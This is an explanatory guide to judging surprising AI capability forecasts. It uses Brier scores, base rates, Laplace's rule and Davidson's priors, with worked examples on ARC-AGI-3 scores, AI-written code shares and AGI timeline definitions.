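# How to judge surprising forecasts about AI capabilities and decide which to prepare for

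## What an AI capability forecast is, and the two ways to misjudge one

An artificial intelligence (AI) capability forecast is a statement about what an AI system will be able to do by some date. "By the end of 2027 an AI system will audit a small company's accounts without help" is a forecast, and so is "no AI system will do that before 2040". Later events can show either one to be wrong. Company founders, academics, survey panels and hobbyists publish forecasts all the time, and the people who plan for schools, hospitals or power grids cannot prepare for every one.

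A capability claim is narrower than an impact claim, which concerns AI's effects on jobs, output, security or society. An AI system might be able to audit accounts for years before any regulator accepts its signature. The capability claim would then be true, while a forecast of mass unemployment among auditors turned out false. Planners who hear the capability claim and prepare for mass unemployment have misread the claim before considering how likely it is.

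### Probabilities, base rates and scores

A forecast is most useful when it gives a probability, a number from 0% to 100% for how strongly the forecaster expects the event. Words are a poor substitute because people interpret them differently. Hickman's *How Not To Predict The Future* describes an exercise from the 1960s in which Sherman Kent of the CIA asked 23 NATO analysts to turn the stock phrases of intelligence reports into numbers. "Probable" could mean 30% to one reader and 80% to another. A minister who hears that human-level AI is "probable" this decade therefore can't tell how likely the forecaster thinks it is.

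Weather services base their probabilities on models and decades of measurements, but AI forecasters mostly rely on judgment, because the historical data are thin or the event is so unusual that old data may not apply. They still start from a reference class, which is a set of past cases similar enough to the present one to learn from. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere gives the example of someone considering founding a startup, who could look up the success rate of startups, of new businesses in general, or of startups that friends have founded. These three rates will differ, and there is no rule for choosing the right one.

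Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events an 80% chance, about 80 in 100 of them will happen. We can therefore learn almost nothing about calibration from a single forecast.

The usual way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 every time, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

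The error is squared so that forecasters do best by publishing what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is p and publishes q. Her expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which simplifies to (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The second term does not depend on q, and the first is lowest when q equals p. If she believes the chance is 80%, her expected score is 0.16 if she publishes 80%, 0.20 if she publishes 100%, and 0.25 if she publishes 50%. But Sempere notes that forecasters who compete on such scores have a reason to keep what they know to themselves.

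Hickman, who works at the Forecasting Research Institute, gives a real example from her own mistakes. In September 2022 she forecast whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed the ways he might leave office, gave each a small probability, and calculated the chance that none of them would happen. She got 72%, while the crowd on the same forecasting platform was at 94%. Xi stayed in office, so her forecast scores 0.078 and the crowd's 0.004. Her list had made change look more likely than it was, because she could easily think of ways Xi might leave but had trouble estimating such small probabilities.

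A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Suppose 20 of 100 possible events happen. A forecaster who gives every event a 20% chance is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16, where lower is better. A colleague gives 90% to twenty of the events, of which 18 happen, and 2.5% to the other eighty, of which two happen. She is also perfectly calibrated, but her average score is under 0.04, and only her forecasts help anyone decide which of the 100 events to prepare for.

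### False alarms and misses

A false alarm means preparing for something that does not happen, and a miss means failing to prepare for something that does. Both terms describe how someone acted on a forecast, whereas the Brier score measures the forecast's accuracy. If a city buys snowploughs because of a 30% chance of a hard winter and the winter is mild, that is a false alarm, but neither the city nor its forecaster necessarily made a mistake. A habit of believing startling claims too readily or too seldom is the mistake worth worrying about, because it produces the same error repeatedly.

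Herbert Simon's 1965 forecast is the classic case of too much confidence. In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, he predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do. Simon was an economist and one of the founders of AI research. A decade earlier, he, Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in mathematical logic. His forecast specified a capability and a date, so it could be tested, and it turned out to be wrong. In 1985 computers played good chess but could not clean a hotel room. A government that had believed him and stopped training nurses in 1975 would have run short of nurses. Simon gave no probability, but if we read his prediction as a certainty, it scores 1.00, the worst possible score.

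More recent forecasts of AI have often erred the other way, with results arriving earlier than the forecasters expected.

The habit of expecting no change is hard to unlearn because it looks like skill until something changes. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of occurring, so that on average fifty years pass before one comes. If that chance applied to each year, two forecasters could be compared by Brier score, which penalizes error. Every January, one says 2% and the other says 0%. Through 49 quiet years, the first is penalized 0.0004 a year and the second nothing, so anyone choosing an adviser on track record in year 49 would choose the second. When the catastrophe comes in year 50, the first forecaster's total penalty reaches 0.98 and the second's reaches 1.00. The better forecaster is ahead by only 0.02, and only once it is too late to use the advice.

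The arithmetic also shows a limit of the Brier score, which doesn't measure how much harm an error does. A planner who ignores every startling claim has no false alarms but is unprepared whenever one comes true. Acting on every claim prevents those misses but leads to preparing for all the false ones too. Only better evidence can reduce both kinds of error. How likely a claim must be before preparing is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind would do.

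### Why a feeling of absurdity is a poor filter

Most people judge startling claims by how silly they sound. How silly a claim sounds depends on how far it is from anything the listener has seen. This test works tolerably well in a settled field, where things nobody has ever seen are unlikely to happen soon. In a field that changes quickly, people's experience goes out of date, and so does their sense of what sounds silly.

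True and false claims about a fast-moving subject can sound equally strange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 startling claims will come true, and that 81 of the 90 false claims and 8 of the 10 true ones sound absurd. A planner who rejects every absurd-sounding claim discards 89 claims, of which about 9% are true, compared with 10% of the original 100. In this example, sounding absurd is almost no reason to doubt a claim, and the planner has discarded 8 of the 10 true claims he needed to prepare for.

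A claim can also stop sounding absurd just because it has been in the headlines for three years, even if nobody has tested it in that time. News can have the same effect in a month. In early 2023, forecasters on INFER, a platform the US government uses, were estimating the chance that Myanmar would hold national elections that year. The ruling junta posted new election rules and announced tests of voting machines, and the crowd's estimate rose from 35% on 10 February to 58% on 6 March. No further signs of an election followed, and Hickman reports that the forecasts were at roughly 0% by 11 December.

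Some developments are never proposed in advance, so nobody gets to judge whether they sound absurd, and a filter on claims can't help with them. Sempere's example is the rise of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Observers in general failed to predict it, and so did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that focused on the future of AI.

Intuition still deserves some weight. Hickman, after describing how elaborate models misled her, advises forecasters to take notice when a model's answer "just feels too high". But her advice is meant for people who regularly make numerical forecasts, and whose sense of what 10% feels like has been tested many times. Even that practice may not carry over to long-range forecasts. Sempere suspects that forecasters who practise on short-term questions learn that things change more slowly than one thinks, a lesson that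 helps them over months but may mislead them over decades.

### How fast one measure moved in 2026

A single series gives an idea of the present pace. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. ARC-AGI-3, which the organisation ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games without instructions: the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach it. People can solve all of the games. AI systems at first could do almost nothing with them, and the best scored about 0.5%. (The earliest reports were lower still, with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in front at 0.37% in the tally on NBot's *What are the top scores on ARC-AGI-3 benchmark?* (2026), an automated news summary.)

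By 1 June Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had raised the record to 1.5%, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A straight line through the old and new records would have reached roughly 3% in September, and a curve that kept tripling at the same pace would have stayed below 10%. On 3 September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone who in June had given a 2% chance to a score above 60% by the end of September would have received a Brier score of 0.96.

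The test's designers also underestimated AI. Before the launch, they expected an AI system to need many more actions than a person, even when it solved a game. But in one of ARC Prize's two test setups, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels.

The 62.7% score depends on the test conditions, though. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that a harness is the software around a model, which sets the tools it can use and what it remembers between requests. Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already found that those two features alone raised the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol,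 as it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Astra's score on the Standard harness also varied with reasoning effort, from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. A chart that mixed results from different harnesses or effort settings could therefore show a large jump even if the model hadn't improved.

The scoring rule also makes the starting point look worse than it was. The score for each level depends on the square of the ratio between the number of actions a human reference took and the number the system took. A system that completes a level in 100 actions when the reference took 10 therefore scores only 1%. Some of the climb from 0.5% may reflect systems completing levels in fewer actions.

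TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news item of 18 November that relays another outlet's report, gives a newer score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and adds that ARC Prize confirmed the result. The score may be no more than a tenth of a point above September's 99.9%, and the item does not name the harness, so the score cannot extend the like-for-like series. The item also reports user complaints that the model stops during long tasks to ask odd questions and repeats steps in loops. On one index of coding ability, the model scored the same as GPT-6 Astra.

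So a steep curve on a benchmark can mislead in both directions. Anyone who took the 1.5% score in June as a lasting limit risked a miss, and anyone who took the 99.9% score in September as proof of artificial general intelligence (AGI) risked a false alarm. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It declined to claim that Astra had reached AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the world outside them mostly lacks.

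### The order of the steps

To improve on a gut reaction, a planner can take a claim through eight steps in order. The first is to restate the claim, because nobody can find a base rate for a claim that has no clear meaning. The planner looks at the evidence before the reputation of the person who offers it, since a famous name, such as Simon's, affects how the planner reads everything afterwards. The planner estimates the probability before considering costs, so that the wish to avoid an expensive preparation does not lower the estimate unnoticed. Costs must still be included, because the forecast is meant to inform a decision. Sempere complains that AI forecasting has seldom had a specific decision to inform, and has lost much of its value as a result.

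1. Restate the claim so that later events can settle it.
2. Find a base rate in a suitable reference class.
3. Check the grounding: the measured evidence and the mechanism that the claim can point to, beyond the confidence of the person who makes it.
4. Extend the measured trends and look for the places where they could fail.
5. Judge the source.
6. Combine the evidence into a probability.
7. Weigh the cost of a false alarm against the cost of a miss.
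8. Prepare.

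## Restating the claim so that it can be judged

The forecast "AI will soon do the work of a paralegal" is too vague to be proved wrong. In five years, its author and a critic could still disagree about whether it came true, one citing a chatbot that drafts legal letters and the other a law firm that still employs forty paralegals. Before using the claim, a planner has to restate it so that an outsider could judge whether it came true.

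### What a testable claim has to specify

1. Which system? It could be a product on public sale, a laboratory prototype or any system at all. The claim should also name the harness, which made a large difference to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3.
2. Which task? The planner needs a set of cases that the system has not seen before.
3. How reliably, and at what cost? METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures time horizons: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview the horizon was at least 16 hours at 50% success, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. At 80% success it was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).
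4. With how much human help? A person who corrects the system halfway through is doing part of the task.
5. By what date? "Soon" never expires.
6. Judged by whom? The claimant is a poor choice, and so is a rival.

The paralegal claim might then read: "By 31 December 2027, an AI system on public sale will review 200 commercial leases it has not seen before and find at least 95% of the clauses that three property lawyers consider risky, with at most two false warnings per lease, for under $20 a lease. A person may upload the files but may not correct the system. The three lawyers will count the results." Without the limit on false warnings, a system could pass by flagging every clause. This claim covers only a small part of a paralegal's job, so a planner who cares about the whole job needs several such claims.

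### Four types of prediction

Some claims don't involve a date. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) sorts predictions about AI into four types, and each type needs a different test.

Timeline and outcome forecasts give a date for a milestone, such as a machine passing the Turing test by 2000. (In a Turing test, judges hold typed conversations and try to tell the machine from a person.) Anyone can score these forecasts once the date has passed.

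Scenarios are conditional. For example, huge numbers of ordinary people would lose their jobs if AI matched human abilities and cost little to copy and run. If nobody builds such a system, the prediction is never tested. The planner needs to estimate both how likely the condition is and how likely the outcome would be if the condition were met.

Plans are also conditional, but on somebody carrying out a particular project. One example is the prediction that scanning a human brain and simulating the scan would produce AI. Decades without success are weak evidence against a plan that nobody has tried.

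Armstrong and his co-authors call the last type "issues and metastatements", which are claims about the whole field or obstacles within it. They cite the claim that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Such a claim has no deadline, but a single counterexample would refute it.

When a claim is too vague or too philosophical to test, Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for "the most reasonable falsifiable version". The restatement should neither strengthen nor weaken the original. They warn against a debating trick, which Schopenhauer described, of broadening an opponent's claim to make it easier to refute while narrowing one's own to make it easier to defend.

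Armstrong and colleagues apply the rule to an argument by Bruce Edmonds, who showed that no intelligence can outperform all others in every circumstance. A program could still outperform every human in every situation a human will ever meet, so a planner can learn almost nothing about the future from this result, even though it seems at first to rule out AI altogether. A restated claim often rules out less than the original seemed to, and is more likely to be true. The person who made the claim may reject the new version. They don't think this invalidates the restatement, but a planner should still check whether the objection is fair.

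### Capability, deployment and impact

A deployment claim is about how widely people use AI for a task, and it falls between a capability claim and an impact claim. With driverless cars, for example, a capability claim is that a car can cross a city at night without a human driver. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes a deployment question from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a survey run by the Forecasting Research Institute, about when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips. An impact claim is that taxi drivers' wages will fall by a quarter. Each claim can come true years before the next, and the later ones may never come true.

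The commentator Richard Hanania argued in 2026 that people in the AI industry have earned trust in their forecasts of AI's capabilities, but not in their forecasts of its impact. In his view, those who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, while the growth, job losses and upheaval in daily life that others predicted had not appeared. He finds their absence puzzling because the capability forecasts did so well. His argument gives planners a reason not to assume that a forecaster who was right about capabilities will also be right about impact. It is weaker as evidence that the effects will never come, since they could be late.

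Software offers a partial explanation. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Autonomous coding agents, together with the tools that came before them, raised the number of commits (saved changes to a project) by 180%, but finished software increased far less. A planner who took the 180% as a forecast of growth in finished software would have been badly wrong, even though the measurement was sound.

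People who grade old forecasts mix up the levels too. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that has language models check its verdicts, lists this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023. The increase is good evidence against Hinton's advice, which made sense only if hospitals were going to need fewer radiologists. It can't settle whether his capability claim was right, because hospitals might hire more radiologists even if software were better at reading scans.

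### A worked example: AI writing 90% of the code

At a Council on Foreign Relations event on 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered a question about jobs. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he thought that in three to six months the world would be at a point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world where AI is writing essentially all ...". He said programmers would still have to decide what the program was for, settle its overall design and judge whether it was secure.

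The twelve-month part is hardly a forecast, because "may" is compatible with any outcome. The first part is a timeline with a deadline of 10 September 2025. It is also a deployment claim, since Amodei said what AI would be writing, not what it could write. He did not give a probability or say whose code he meant or what counts as code. "The code" most naturally means code in general. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* adopts a narrower reading as the charitable one, limiting the claim to Anthropic.

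Several groups have measured something close to this in different ways. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in open-source projects written in Python. DX (2025), which sells measurement tools to software teams, asked developers how much of their merged code (code accepted into a team's shared code base) AI had written without major human rewrites. It published a later round in *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026). Redwood Research, an AI safety group, based its estimates partly on private conversations with Anthropic employees, and Anthropic counted lines in its own code base.

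| What counts as "the code" | When | Share written by AI | At least 90%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions by US developers on GitHub (*Who is using AI to code?*) | December 2024 | about 30% | No |
| Merged code at 266 firms, self-reported (DX) | October to December 2025 | 22% | No |
| All lines merged at Anthropic (Redwood Research) | October 2025 | about 50% | No |
| Lines merged by a minority of Anthropic's teams (Redwood Research) | October 2025 | about 90% | Roughly |
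| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once (Redwood Research) | October 2025 | probably nearer 90% than 50% | Possibly |
| All lines merged at Anthropic (Anthropic) | May 2026 | over 80% | Unclear |
| Code at more than 400 firms, self-reported (DX) | April to June 2026 | 51.9% | No |

The forecast was wrong by a wide margin on its natural reading, and it was also wrong for Anthropic's merged code as a whole. It held only for some teams, or if throwaway scripts count. In autumn 2025 Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then narrowed that to many of its teams when Benioff pressed him. A planner who had written down in March how the forecast would be measured would not have needed to argue about that in October.

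The choice of measure can matter more than a year of progress. The classifier found about 30% in December 2024, three months before Amodei spoke, and DX's developers reported 22% a year later. AI use almost certainly didn't fall in between. The two figures cover different programmers and different kinds of code, so a chart joining them would be meaningless.

The forecast's score also depends on which code is counted. Redwood Research suggests reading Amodei's "three to six months" as roughly a 65% chance of success within six months. If only lines merged at Anthropic count, that forecast has a Brier score of 0.42, well above the 0.25 baseline (lower is better). If all useful code counts and the share did reach 90%, the score is 0.12.

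A large change can happen even when a forecast misses its deadline. Before February 2025 Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's merged code, and by May 2026 it wrote over 80%. Anthropic considers that figure conservative, because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. In October, Redwood Research had guessed that code would reach the 90% mark nine to fifteen months after the original forecast. That guess was a much better guide than Amodei's date or a flat dismissal of his forecast.

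AI could write 90% of the code while doing much less than 90% of the work. Suppose a programmer still writes her usual 100 lines a day, and AI adds 900 lines of small scripts that nobody would have bothered to write before. AI now writes 90% of the lines. METR (2026) raises the possibility that such low-stakes code is only 5% to 20% as valuable as ordinary code. At 10%, the 900 lines are worth 90 ordinary ones, so her total output is 1.9 times as valuable as before, though it has ten times as many lines. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code* quotes Amodei saying that a firm where AI writes 90% of the code usually needs "just as many software engineers", and perhaps more. Anyone who cut a computer science course because of his 90% forecast was acting on an impact claim that he hadn't made.

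### How definitions move dates

"When will we have AGI?" can't be answered until someone defines AGI. The forecasting platform Metaculus once asked *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* and defined AGI as a single system that could pass four tests that a typical college-educated person could pass. The system had to pass a Turing test, score 90% on a set of common-sense language puzzles, match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics part of the SAT, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. If people disagreed about the result, the question's author and two AI experts would vote.

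Metaculus now calls this "weakly general" AI, and has a separate, harder question for "general" AI. According to a copy on Longterm Wiki, the harder question's requirements include passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who try to expose the machine, and having a robot assemble a model car. At the end of October 2025, the page for Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) showed an estimate of October 2027 for the weak version and June 2033 for the harder one. By late July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions gave August 2028 and October 2032. The gap had narrowed, but the estimates were still about four years apart, even though a newspaper might call either system AGI.

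The Forecasting Research Institute uses a stricter definition of AGI for its LEAP panel. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as equivalent human labour. In spring 2026, the median expert expected this in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Part of the difference from the Metaculus dates must come from who answered, since LEAP recruits experts and Metaculus is open to anyone. The gap between the two Metaculus questions is better evidence of the effect of wording, because both forecasts come from the same platform on the same day.

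Those LEAP dates also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, a condition often missing from headlines. The panel gave that an 80% chance, and the median date if it happens is 2050. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and the date by which AGI is more likely than not falls some years later. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, or about 20% overall. The 40% and 20% figures are approximate because they combine medians from separate answers. A school system planning for the next fifteen years might care more about that 20% chance than about the 2050 median.

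A forecast's meaning also depends on who judges the outcome. For its AGI question, the Forecasting Research Institute asks whether more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that AGI exists. An earlier LEAP question described several possible states of AI in 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one. A forecaster certain that 30% would choose the fastest scenario would answer 30%, even if she saw no chance of it winning a majority. Readers could easily mistake her answer for a 30% probability that the scenario will happen. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) also objected that even the slowest scenario came close to AGI. The institute revised its report after critics pointed out the problem with the framing.

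### Claims with several steps

Many startling claims combine several smaller claims that must all be true. Suppose someone predicts that by 2030 AI will prepare most small firms' tax returns in some country. A system must become accurate enough, its price must be low enough, the tax authority must accept the returns, somebody must take on liability for mistakes, and most firms must switch. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Each step sounds likely, and so does the whole story, but it will probably not come true. Armstrong and colleagues recommend searching for hidden assumptions for much the same reason, because a prediction doesn't apply to futures in which its assumptions fail.

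The same arithmetic can make almost anything look unlikely. If a sceptic splits each of the five steps in two and again gives every part 80%, the answer drops to 11%, even though nothing else has changed. Each half-step would need a probability of about 89% to keep the estimate the same. People rarely make that adjustment, because 80% feels reasonable for any step that will probably happen. Hickman's list of ways Xi Jinping might leave office had the opposite effect because any one of them would have been enough, so each one she added raised her estimate of the chance that he would leave.

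Some of the steps may be unnecessary. We can check by imagining that a step fails and asking whether the claim could still come true. For example, if firms would accept the risk of errors themselves, nobody else has to take on liability, so that step should be removed.

Steps also tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI improves quickly, in which case each of the five steps has a 95% chance of success, and a 30% chance that it improves slowly, in which case each has a 45% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.45). But the chance that all five succeed is 0.7 × 0.95⁵ + 0.3 × 0.45⁵, or about 55%, because if the first step succeeds, AI is probably improving quickly, which makes the other steps more likely to succeed too. Multiplying the five 80% figures as if the steps were independent would give only 33%.

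If all we know is that each of five steps has an 80% chance on its own, the chance of all five could be anything from 0% to 80%. So a planner should estimate the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, multiply these estimates, and then estimate the whole claim directly as a check. If the product is 11% and the direct estimate is 50%, at least one of them is wrong, and it is usually best to check the list of steps first.

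## Finding a base rate when nothing like it has happened before

After restating a claim, a planner asks how often similar things have happened. For a startling claim, there are often no obvious precedents to count. In 2015, no country had ever left the eurozone, so nobody could estimate the chance of a Greek exit by counting earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, on using broader categories instead. A Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before.

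### Choosing reference classes

Davidson (2021) wrote *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* for Open Philanthropy, which funds work on the risks of advanced AI. The report describes a way to choose among reference classes that makes the forecaster's judgment visible. The forecaster lists several classes that each share a different feature with the event, estimates a rate for each, and gives more weight to the classes that resemble the event more closely.

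It helps to write down the reference classes before looking up their rates. A planner who sees the rates first can easily keep only the classes that give the answer she wanted. She should also report the lowest and highest rates next to her preferred estimate, because an average doesn't show how far apart the rates are.

People often make the mistake of estimating how long a goal will take from a list of famous successes. Davidson lists 11 ambitious goals that scientists and engineers reached, with a median time of 75 years. That figure is too optimistic as a typical wait because the list leaves out every goal that nobody has reached, so Davidson lowers his estimate of the chance of success.

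### Laplace's rule

If people have tried something n times and always failed, the estimated chance of success should still be above zero. Dividing successes by attempts, the simplest estimate, gives zero, which can't be right after three failures and would rule out every invention until the day it appeared. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a better method while considering how sure we can be that the sun will rise tomorrow.

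Suppose every trial has the same chance of success, p, and before the first trial we consider every value of p from 0 to 1 equally likely. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The average of this over all values of p is 1/(n + 1), and the average for n + 1 failures in a row is 1/(n + 2). The chance that the next trial fails after n failures is the second average divided by the first, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance that it succeeds is 1/(n + 2).

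Davidson applies the rule to AGI, which he defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Historians usually date AI research from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so he counts 64 failed years up to the end of 2020. The chance of success in 2021 was then 1/66. The chance of failure in all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81. Almost everything cancels, leaving 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 was about 20%. (Davidson's report prints 81/82 as the last factor, which is one year too many and would give about 21%.)

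Davidson doesn't believe this number. In 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. Even Herbert Simon, whose 1965 forecast was far too optimistic, predicted it within twenty years. The rule also gives different answers depending on what counts as a trial. With one trial every two years instead of every year, the chance of success in the first ten years falls from 91% to 83%, and with one trial a month it rises to 99%.

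### Davidson's repair

Davidson keeps Laplace's method but lets the forecaster choose four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the first trial. Laplace's rule sets it at 50%.
- The number of virtual successes determines how quickly failures lower the estimate. It works as if the forecaster had already seen some successes and failures before the first real trial. The more of them she has imagined, the less each real failure matters.
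- The start date determines how many failures count.
- The definition of a trial can be a year, or a given increase in the number of researchers or the amount of computing power.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson's preferred first-trial probability is about 1/300, with one virtual success, so the chance after 64 failures is 1/364. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years is 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, which is 363/379, or 95.8%. That leaves a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036, which matches the figure in Davidson's report.

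With one virtual success, the chance of success within the next m years after n failed years simplifies to m/(N − 1 + n + m). Here that is 16/379, and it would be 16/81 with Laplace's N of 2.

Everything now depends on N. Davidson estimates it from four reference classes. The chances in the third column follow from the shortcut.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson finds it |
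|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | below 8.9% | Weakly informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
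| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% | Least informative |

The cautious estimate of 1/300 comes from a judgment that a serious research field has a 25% chance of reaching a central goal within a century, since 100/(299 + 100) is about 25%. The conjectures have the best data of the four classes, but proving a theorem has little in common with building AGI. Davidson calls all four arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ from him by a factor of three or more.

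The start date and the number of virtual successes matter much less. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, moving the start date from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 4.2% to 4.8%. Changing the number of virtual successes from 0.5 to 2 raises it from 3.6% to 4.7%.

The definition of a trial makes a bigger difference. Davidson also tries counting each 1% increase in total research effort as a trial, and separately each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system. Both were growing quickly, so he expected many more such trials in the years to 2036 than a count of calendar years would suggest. His central estimate rises from 4% to 8% when he counts research effort and to 15% when he counts computing power.

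Davidson then combines the three definitions, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible. His final estimate is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) mistakenly gives his first-trial probability as 4%, which is actually one of his results for 2036. Using 4% as the first-trial probability would give about 15% by 2036.

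The simplest version of this base rate has fallen since 2021. By the end of 2025 there were 69 failed years, and 11 years remained up to the end of 2036, so the shortcut gives 11/379, or 2.9%. AI systems have become far more capable since 2021, and Claude now writes most of Anthropic's merged code. This progress doesn't affect the 2.9%, because Davidson deliberately left out evidence of how close researchers are to AGI. In 2021 he thought leaving it out made his near-term estimates too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. That reason for lowering the estimates is weaker now. The versions based on research effort and computing power would need new counts of both.

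The 8% estimate is a starting point from 2021, so a planner still has to adjust it for what has happened since, as in the worked cases on combining evidence.

### How often technologies jump ahead of trend

People sometimes make the startling claim that an AI system will soon do something that the trend puts decades away. The base rate for such claims is how often technologies have leapt ahead of their trends. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for such leaps in 38 trends, including bridge spans and the temperatures at which materials superconduct.

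The researchers measured each leap in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years and is 95 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts calls a leap of 10 to 100 years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a leap robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation would have reached the new point by then.

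*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten events that caused large, robust leaps in the trends it examines. Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one such leap, and leaps occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. For example, over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a leap equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

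Some leaps came when steady progress passed a threshold. Aeroplanes improved gradually after 1903, but they could not break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to cross nonstop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. AI could produce similar surprises if systems improve steadily at each part of a job but cannot complete the whole job until they are reliable enough.

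The 32% is probably too high for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that it expected to contain leaps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* has less of this selection bias because it takes 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. Its author judged that 12 of them (24%) had made a big leap, and guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That leaves 4 in 50, or 8%, which the author rounds to 10%. This estimate is based on less measurement than the 32%, though, because the judgments came mostly from reading Wikipedia articles.

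The rate also depends on how broad a technology is. A commenter who had worked on the AI Impacts study noted that the list included both robotics and condoms. A broad field such as robotics contains many separate measures, any of which might leap. A rate of 0.1% a year on one measure is about 1% a decade. If a planner follows 50 independent measures, the chance that at least one leaps within a decade is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

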